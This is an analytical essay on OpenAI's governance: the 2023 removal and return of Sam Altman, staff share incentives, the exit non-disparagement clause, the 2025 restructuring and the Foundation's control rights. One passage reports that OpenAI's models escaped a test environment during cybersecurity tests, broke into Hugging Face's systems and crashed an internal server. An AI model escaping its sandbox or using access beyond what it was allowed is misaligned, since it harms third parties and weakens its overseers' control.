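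Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces much of his testimony. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Removal had not seemed feasible to him until several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were not "obviously friendly with Sam".

The four directors did not need anyone's permission to remove Altman. Investors and employees had no vote on who ran OpenAI. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury in 2026 that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board. He said the board may dismiss a chief executive if it decides that person is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

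The only reason the directors gave publicly was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it hard for them to do their job. They gave no examples.

In May 2024, Toner gave some of the board's reasons for removing Altman in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She had co-written a paper that seemed to compare OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and she accused Altman of lying to other directors afterwards to get her off the board. Then, in October 2023, two executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman either, and sent screenshots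 to support their account.

Some of these examples are weaker than they sound. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* notes that the model behind ChatGPT had been publicly available since March 2022 and that nobody expected the chatbot to become so popular. Altman's silence about the launch would be misconduct only if the board had asked to be told about such things. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point supported removing Toner. The charge about safety processes matters most for a board whose purpose was to put safety ahead of profit, but Toner gave the least detail about it.

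According to sworn testimony, Sutskever wrote the independent directors a 52-page memo at their request. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported.

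Four people who worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts under oath, but their accounts were not independent. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He admitted that he had believed what she told him and had not spoken to several of the people involved, including those said to have been present. One allegation was that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through one, and that he realised in hindsight he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. The directors clearly distrusted Altman, and Toner traced her distrust to years of her own dealings with him, but outsiders have much less evidence on whether he told any particular lie.

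### What the employees were about to sell

OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their shares on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which selected investors agree to buy from existing holders. When the board dismissed Altman, a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture capital firm, was in its final stages. It valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

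Thrive and its partners planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other investors, The Information reported. OpenAI would issue no new shares, so all the money would go to the sellers. If OpenAI's 770 employees had been the only sellers, $1 billion would have averaged $1.3 million each. Investors had valued the company at about $28 billion in April 2023, according to HRKatha, so the holdings of staff who had joined before then had roughly tripled in value in about half a year.

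A hypothetical employee has shares worth $4 million at the new price and plans to sell half of them for $2 million, ignoring tax and the caps on returns. Altman's removal could have turned out in several ways for this employee.

| Outcome | Cash from the sale | Value of the shares kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sale goes ahead at $86 billion | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| The sale goes ahead at April's $28 billion | $0.65 million | $0.65 million | $1.3 million |
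| Thrive withdraws and the value falls to $28 billion | nothing | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Most of the staff leave and the shares become worthless | nothing | nothing | nothing |

The second and third rows have the same total, but an employee who wanted to buy a house would much prefer the second. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they now expected no sale, or one at a lower price. By Saturday night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back.

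### Five days

The directors made Murati interim chief executive on Friday, and also removed Brockman as the board's chairman. They wanted him to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours, and three senior researchers then resigned too.

That weekend the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were a lot more supportive. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

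Murati led the effort to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. But Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote on the board's decisions. On Sunday it promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked at OpenAI or Microsoft. The offer strengthened the staff's position, because employees who threatened to resign could now move to Microsoft together.

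By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97 per cent, had signed a letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wrote that they might leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned, Altman and Brockman returned, and the board appointed two new lead independent directors. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the letter, in which they suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as one of the two. Sutskever, who had already publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, also signed.

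Investors were also pushing for Altman's return. Some explored suing the board, although it is hard to see what they could have claimed after accepting in writing that they might lose their entire investment for the sake of the mission. Thrive, which led the investors trying to bring Altman back, was also about to buy the employees' shares, and could hurt the staff by not completing the purchase.

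The directors settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also came back, but neither got a board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. On 29 November Altman and Taylor told the staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that the new directors had promised an independent review of what had happened. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

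The share sale closed early in 2024 at the same $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Jensen and Meckling would have expected a lower price, since the board had just dismissed a very successful chief executive. Investors may have thought OpenAI's growth made up for the risk of another dismissal. They may also have decided, after seeing how the episode ended, that the risk was smaller than the company's legal documents implied.

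### Why nearly everyone signed

Toner said that some employees backed Altman because they were about to earn a lot from the tender offer, but she also cited other motives, such as attachment to their teams and fear of losing their jobs. No published figures show how many of the 747 signatories planned to sell shares, or how much they planned to sell. Since almost the whole company signed, the signatories must have included new recruits with few shares to sell.

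Sutskever's case counts somewhat against a purely financial explanation, although he was the only one of the four directors known to hold OpenAI equity and the one who publicly changed sides. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that he testified he had not been worried about losing his shares and had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. His stake, which he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, gives him some reason to remember it that way. But he had once turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI, and unlike the outside directors, he worked every day among people who were furious with him.

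Employees also had reasons to like Altman. He testified that he gave early staff equity interests of his own worth several times the $3.75 million he had donated to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). But many people who wanted him back did not trust him. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against him and then led the campaign for his return. The letter contained much criticism of the board and little praise of Altman.

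Much of that criticism concerned the board's silence. The signatories complained that the directors had never provided written evidence, despite many requests. The directors had a 52-page memo of evidence, but publishing it would have exposed Murati as the main source, and its second-hand stories might not have held up well. The staff therefore had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation nobody would explain. Sutskever had not expected them to feel strongly either way, which suggests the directors had barely thought about how to persuade them.

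Toner thought fear of Altman also played a part. She said some employees had seen him retaliate against critics and did not dare oppose his return once their colleagues began to demand it. If she is right, the 97 per cent figure overstates his support, because some employees signed the public letter for fear of a boss who might soon return.

The most widely shared motive was probably fear for the company. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission, and the signatories quoted her remark back to the board. The remark was defensible as a statement about a nonprofit's duties, because OpenAI's purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and closing the company could conceivably serve that purpose. Sutskever could also imagine such a case, but he testified that November 2023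 was "definitely" not one. Employees heard a director say, without explanation, that their work, team and savings were expendable.

Fear for the company also helps explain how the threat to resign became credible. In their letter, employees said Microsoft had jobs for everyone, but not that it would replace anyone's OpenAI shares. An employee who left alone would have put a lot of money at risk. But employees gave up almost nothing by signing, and each signature made staying riskier. Once almost everyone had signed, staying looked as risky as leaving alone, because shares in a company with 23 employees would be worth very little.

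That makes it hard to tell whether employees were motivated by greed or devotion. Those who cared only about the share sale and those who cared only about OpenAI's research both wanted the company to survive, and both had been told that it could survive only under Altman. The directors could not win over either group without offering a believable alternative.

### The outside review

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review and announced that Altman would rejoin the board after less than four months off it.

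WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for removing Altman and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, held a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond.

That last phrase sets a low standard for a chief executive. Boards often dismiss people whose conduct does not oblige them to, so it is more useful to ask whether the directors had good enough reasons. WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This fits Toner's account better than it first appears to. She said that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about safety, not that a particular product was dangerous.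 Schizer made a similar point in court, arguing that if Altman had falsely said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, the board could not accept the false statement even if the model turned out to be safe.

OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The two members of the committee that hired the lawyers owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and the staff letter had proposed one of them, Taylor. A finding that Altman had to go would have restarted the crisis they had been appointed to end. This does not show that the committee members were biased, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

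In an essay for *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they called for government regulation, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). They had a stake in this view because they had lost their board seats in the dispute. But they had also joined a board whose members believed that such self-governance could work, and McCauley testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist investors.

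### Shares and silence

In the same month, it emerged that OpenAI had been using employees' shares to keep former staff quiet. Employees at technology companies usually earn, or vest, their shares over several years and keep the vested ones when they leave. At OpenAI, a departing employee with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to a termination letter that the news site Vox obtained and Hasnain quotes. The agreement also barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

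Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he resigned in 2024 because he wanted to stay free to talk about the company's conduct. Time reported that he expected to lose equity worth about $2 million, which he estimated was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign meets Spence's test of a costly signal unusually well. The shares already belonged to him, they made up most of what his family had, and someone who cared mainly about money would have signed. His refusal is a much stronger signal than Altman's lack of equity. Kokotajlo may have lost nothing, because OpenAI backed down, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

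After Vox published its first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said "i did not know this was happening and i should have". OpenAI then wrote to former employees, saying it had not cancelled their units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would release former staff from their promises not to criticise the company and remove such promises from its standard exit papers.

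Altman's claim of ignorance is open to doubt. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month before. But Kwon's signature was on a termination letter that spelled out the condition. According to Business Insider, Vox also published company documents dated April 2023 that Altman had signed, as evidence against his claim. His signature does not prove that he knew, because a busy chief executive can sign papers without reading them closely. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied directly to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov was hardly neutral, since by then he worked for Anthropic and was supporting part of Musk's case.

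The clause also weakened the board. McCauley had testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the directors informed, and Toner called the chief executive the board's main source of information about the company. Former employees are a natural second source because they know the business and no longer depend on it for a salary, but OpenAI made many of them choose between speaking and keeping their largest asset.

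### Stock pay since then

OpenAI's employees now have far more at stake than they had in 2023. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that average for about 4,000 employees in 2025, or roughly $6 billion in all. That was about 46 per cent of revenue. Before Google went public, its stock pay averaged about a quarter of a million dollars per employee, adjusted for inflation. OpenAI's 2025 grants were worth about six times the $1 billion that Thrive's group had planned to spend in the 2023 tender offer.

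If the board delayed a model for safety tests and the share price fell by 5 per cent, an employee with only the average 2025 grant would lose $75,000, and someone who had collected such grants for several years would lose far more. The strongest financial pressure against a delay could therefore come from the researchers and engineers who would have to carry it out, even if the chief executive owned no shares.

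OpenAI pays this much largely because competitors are trying to hire the same people. If it paid high salaries in cash instead of shares, staff would have less reason to fear a fall in the share price, but OpenAI would need billions of dollars more in cash each year. It would also lose one way of keeping employees, who often stay to collect unvested shares.

### What the directors could enforce

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, appointed two successors and refused for several days to resign, but they could not make the successors support them or the staff work under anyone else. Their strongest remaining threat was to let OpenAI collapse, which would have hurt investors and employees badly. Toner seemed willing to consider this, but Sutskever was not, and without him the directors who had dismissed Altman no longer had a majority.

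The board still had enough power to win some concessions with that threat. Altman had to accept a review and a few months off the board, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner has pointed out that staff had been given two choices, Altman's immediate return with a board of his own choosing or the end of the company, and that the result was neither.

The board might have achieved more with better preparation. The directors could have commissioned an outside inquiry before acting, secured a successor who had seen the evidence, and told employees on the first day what would happen to the share sale. Toner says Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine them if he had suspected anything, and his response after the dismissal makes her fear look reasonable. But secrecy also kept the evidence from the employees and investors whose support the directors turned out to need.

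A second attempt to remove Altman might not end the same way. Organising 4,000 employees is harder than organising 770, and few companies could offer all of them jobs and replace $6 billion a year in stock. But employees now have more to lose if the share price falls, and OpenAI has taken money from many more investors since 2023.

A board without the support of either group has the most power when it refuses things that need its consent. It can turn down a merger, withhold a grant of shares from the chief executive or block a change in the company's legal form, all without anyone else's cooperation. Dismissing a popular leader is much harder, because several hundred employees have to be willing to work for the successor.

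## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the price of nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI's leaders began planning to change its legal form again. They needed the consent of the nonprofit's board, most of whose members had joined since Altman's dismissal. Their first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The version they completed on 28 October 2025 kept that control but abolished the limits on what investors and employees could earn. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares in return for giving up its claim on everything above those limits.

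### The plan of 2024

Much of the pressure to restructure came from investors. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that let investors ask for their money back if it did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, which it could cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Investors disliked the ceiling on their profits, and they had recently seen the board dismiss the chief executive without consulting them.

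In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The corporation would have run its own affairs, leaving the nonprofit with no power over how OpenAI developed AI. The nonprofit would have become a rich grant-maker, owning some of the shares and spending the proceeds on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

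OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with charitable assets in California, so the attorney general of either state could have gone to court to stop the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in this case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024. Hwang and Lund observed that attorneys general seldom have the resources to watch nonprofits closely, but for a case this large Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis.

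### Musk's bid and the value of control

A charity that gives up control of a business should get a fair price in return. Otherwise, it is making a gift to the other owners. The price has to cover the charity's control rights as well as its claim on future profits. Buyers of ordinary companies pay more per share for a controlling stake, often 20 to 40 per cent above the market price, and economists call the difference a control premium. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, argued that OpenAI's nonprofit should receive such a premium if it gave up control.

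Nobody knew how large the premium should be, because control of OpenAI had never been for sale. On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later, and Taylor said OpenAI was not for sale.

Musk's bid gives a rough idea of the premium for control. At the October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, the 26 per cent stake the nonprofit eventually received would have been worth $41 billion, less than half of his offer. But OpenAI's value was rising quickly, and at the $300 billion valuation SoftBank accepted seven weeks after the bid, the same stake would have been worth $78 billion. Musk's offer was $19 billion higher, or about 25 per cent, which is an ordinary premium.

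This estimate has weaknesses. In February 2025 the nonprofit owned a claim on profits above the caps, which is much harder to value than a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI. Musk also ran a competing AI company and was suing to stop the restructuring, so he may have been willing to pay more than other buyers, or may not have expected the board to accept. He offered to withdraw the bid if OpenAI remained a charity and dropped its plan.

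The board had good grounds to refuse Musk's bid, because a nonprofit's directors do not have to sell to a bidder they think would serve its purpose badly. But the bid made the 2024 plan harder to defend. That plan also transferred control to private owners, and the directors would have had to explain to two attorneys general why those owners should pay less than Musk had offered.

Any bidder's price leaves out part of what control is worth to a charity like OpenAI's nonprofit. If the power to halt a dangerous model spares people around the world $100 billion of harm, a buyer who wants profits will pay nothing for that benefit. Many of the plan's opponents therefore thought the nonprofit should not sell control at any price.

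### The reversal of May 2025

On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers published an open letter, Not For Private Gain, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring. They argued that the nonprofit's control protected the public and that money could not replace it.

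On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. But ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the April petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

The change came after what the Delaware Department of Justice called "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's leaders deserve only limited credit for keeping the nonprofit in charge, because they had proposed the opposite and changed course when two officials who could take them to court objected.

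SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power*. Once the profit caps were gone, investors were evidently willing to accept a nonprofit that appointed the directors. They may have concluded from the events of November 2023 that such a board would seldom dare to act against them.

### Who owns what

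The recapitalisation turned every claim on OpenAI's profits into ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The dollar figures below use the company's valuation at the time, about $500 billion.

| Holder | Share of the company | Value in October 2025 | Power to appoint directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion | all of them |
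| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion | none |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion | none |

Microsoft had reportedly been entitled to roughly 49 per cent of OpenAI's profits after investing more than $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. In the restructuring it accepted a smaller share, 27 per cent, of a company with no cap on its returns. It also kept the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032 and to receive 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, as *OpenAI completed restructuring* notes. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing, Fortune (2025) reported. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

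The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the further the price has risen beyond that. OpenAI describes the additional equity as "significant" but does not state the number of shares.

### Trading the excess for a fixed share

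Under the 2019 rules, investors and employees could earn up to their caps and the nonprofit owned the rest. Whether 26 per cent was a fair exchange depends on the total of those caps, which OpenAI has not published. The table assumes a total of $1 trillion for illustration and leaves out the warrant, which would be worth nothing in either row.

| What OpenAI is eventually worth to all its owners | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
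|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the same when the value *V* satisfies

*V − $1 trillion = 26% × V*,

which gives a value of about $1.35 trillion. Below that the Foundation is better off with its shares, and above it the old claim would have paid more. If the two rows were the only possible outcomes, the old claim would have been worth more on average as long as the larger one had a chance of at least 4.6 per cent.

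The answer depends heavily on the total of the caps. If they had totalled only $250 billion, the old claim would have been worth more than 26 per cent at any value above $338 billion, and OpenAI was worth $500 billion when it completed the deal. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the nonprofit got a fair price. Jennings's advisers at Moelis analysed the transaction, but her announcement did not include a value for what the nonprofit gave up. In California, Bonta relied partly on OpenAI's own representation that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit when he agreed not to object.

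One large advantage of the shares is that the Foundation can use them now. Under the caps, it might have waited decades for its first dollar, or received nothing. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. The timing matters because money for protecting the public from AI is worth more before the danger arrives.

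OpenAI wrote the caps, however, for the case in which AGI makes one company richer than any in history. The nonprofit would then have received most of the wealth and could have distributed it widely. It has now exchanged most of that claim for a larger payment if OpenAI is very successful but falls short of that extreme. This trade is a stranger choice for a charity whose leaders think AGI is close than for an ordinary endowment, which might sensibly make it to reduce risk. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

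The restructuring also changed incentives. Investors and employees now receive 74 cents of every extra dollar of value, however large OpenAI becomes. The Foundation also has a direct interest in the share price. At the end of 2025, a 5 per cent fall would have cost it about $7 billion, which its directors could have spent on medical research or AI safety. Eldar and Ørberg distinguished charities that own a business for its income from those that control one to influence how it behaves, and the OpenAI Foundation now has to do both.

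### Who can appoint and remove the directors

The Foundation's power over the company comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26 per cent stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors while the Foundation holds the Class N shares. It could presumably sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the whole board.

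The Foundation can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain's *November Update* points out that this right is not exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep, although only the Foundation could appoint a replacement.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the company or its main assets, or to weaken the Class N shares. With narrow exceptions, it needs the same approval to issue new shares with the right to vote for directors. The Foundation's board could use these vetoes even without the staff's support.

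The Foundation may give up its Class N shares if its board decides to. It must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction in the Foundation's rights. Bonta can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, but he has no veto and would have to persuade a court to stop it.

The greatest weakness is that seven of the Foundation's eight directors also joined the board of OpenAI Group in October 2025. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation's directors are supposed to supervise the company's directors, so most of them would be supervising themselves. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but it decides who counts as independent. OpenAI did not reply when the news organisation CalMatters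 asked how OpenAI would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

OpenAI promised both states that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. But it first increased the overlap between the two boards in July 2026 by appointing David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both, according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). Both appointees run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026).

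On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its own board but not the company's. OpenAI had said that an existing director would leave the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap more. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

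Christiano would still be an unusual choice if the board wanted only to satisfy a rule. The OpenAI Foundation noted when it appointed him that he led OpenAI's research from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and later founded a nonprofit to work on it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

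### Decisions in which only the mission counts

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance shareholders' returns against other interests. The two attorneys general obtained a provision in OpenAI Group's charter that requires its directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only the mission and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In the hypothetical example at the start, the directors could not treat the shareholders' $25 billion loss as a reason not to delay.

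The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can demand further precautions and can halt a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also had to give the committee a contractual right, described as "an effective approval right", over the company's safety and security actions. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything the directors receive. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign to block the restructuring, counted the mission-only rule among the restructuring's "silver linings", according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

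The rule is narrower than the one it replaced. In the 2019 partnership, the duty to the OpenAI Charter came before investors' returns in every decision. OpenAI Group's directors may now weigh profit in decisions about prices, advertising or which customers to serve, unless they treat the matter as one of safety. Ebrahim (2026), a management scholar at Tufts University, notes that the board decides how to weigh the interests in such cases. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides what counts as a safety matter, and it has not released the contract with the committee. A sale of AI to the armed forces, for example, could be treated as a safety matter or as an ordinary business decision.

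Ebrahim also worries about the mission. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 tax filings described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that later filings dropped such language. The current mission does not mention safety, and Ebrahim thinks this will make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The charter rule partly addresses this concern because it covers safety and security. But directors must judge those matters by a mission whose only commitment is that AGI will benefit everyone, and a director who sincerely believes that faster progress saves lives could read that as a reason to release a model early.

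### The first year

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when OpenAI completed the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has appeared since. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Outsiders do not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost, so they cannot tell whether the committee has yet refused anything OpenAI badly wanted.

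That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's chronology, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

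Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this episode. That may be too harsh, since the rule governs directors' reasons for their decisions, and careless testing does not prove that any director put money first. The incident exposes a more practical limit on oversight, because employees made these decisions within days and nobody has said whether the committee knew about them. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation.

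The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it has staff of its own. OpenAI Group must lend the Foundation any staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The Foundation's directors could therefore insist on more staff if the committee lacks them, but they may hesitate because most of them are also responsible for the company's costs.

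Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the division of labour differently at the trial. He said OpenAI Group does the research and "ensures safety", while the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the Foundation's legal powers. His description is still odd, because the Foundation can veto any release.

The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Shares made up $140.2 billion of this, and rights to further shares made up the other $26.8 billion. The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the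 Gates Foundation. If the shares were still about 26 per cent of OpenAI, the rights raised its economic interest to roughly 31 per cent, which makes what it received for its old claim look somewhat better.

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, equal to 0.025 per cent of its year-end assets. It held the shares for only two months of that year, so its 2026 record is a fairer measure of its giving. In 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

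This is still slow by the usual standards of philanthropy. American private foundations must spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it is not legally a private foundation, but 5 per cent of $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion it initially promised for health care and protection against the risks of AI. A new organisation needs time to hire good people and find good projects, and shares in a private company are hard to sell in bulk. Both difficulties are hard to reconcile with the argument that the nonprofit gave up its larger claim so that it could spend money before AGI arrives.

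### A stock-market listing and a share for the government

The end of the caps also removed an obstacle to OpenAI selling shares to the public. Press reports point to a listing in 2027, and Altman has ruled one out for 2026. In his October 2026 interview with *Vanity Fair*, reported by Dina, he said that after a listing "we will still have a nonprofit that governs us" and that the mission would take priority over returns if the two conflicted. He said "Then it falls" about the possibility that this would lower the share price.

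His promise is consistent with the current documents, because OpenAI cannot take away the Foundation's Class N rights without the Foundation's consent. But the Foundation's board would have to keep the promise. Investment banks and large funds may press for changes before a listing, and nine of the eleven directors whose consent they need will also be responsible for making the listing succeed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

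In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI and wanted other American AI companies to hand over similar stakes, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* (2026). He discussed the idea with President Trump and members of the administration, and argued that it was the best way to share the benefits of AI. He also spoke to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the public to own nearly half of each company.

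At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 per cent of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, and it is unclear who would bear that cost. If OpenAI issued new shares, all existing owners would share the cost, and a Foundation with a 26 per cent stake would fall to 24.7 per cent and lose about $11 billion. If the Foundation supplied the shares itself, it would fall to 21 per cent and lose the full $42.5 billion.

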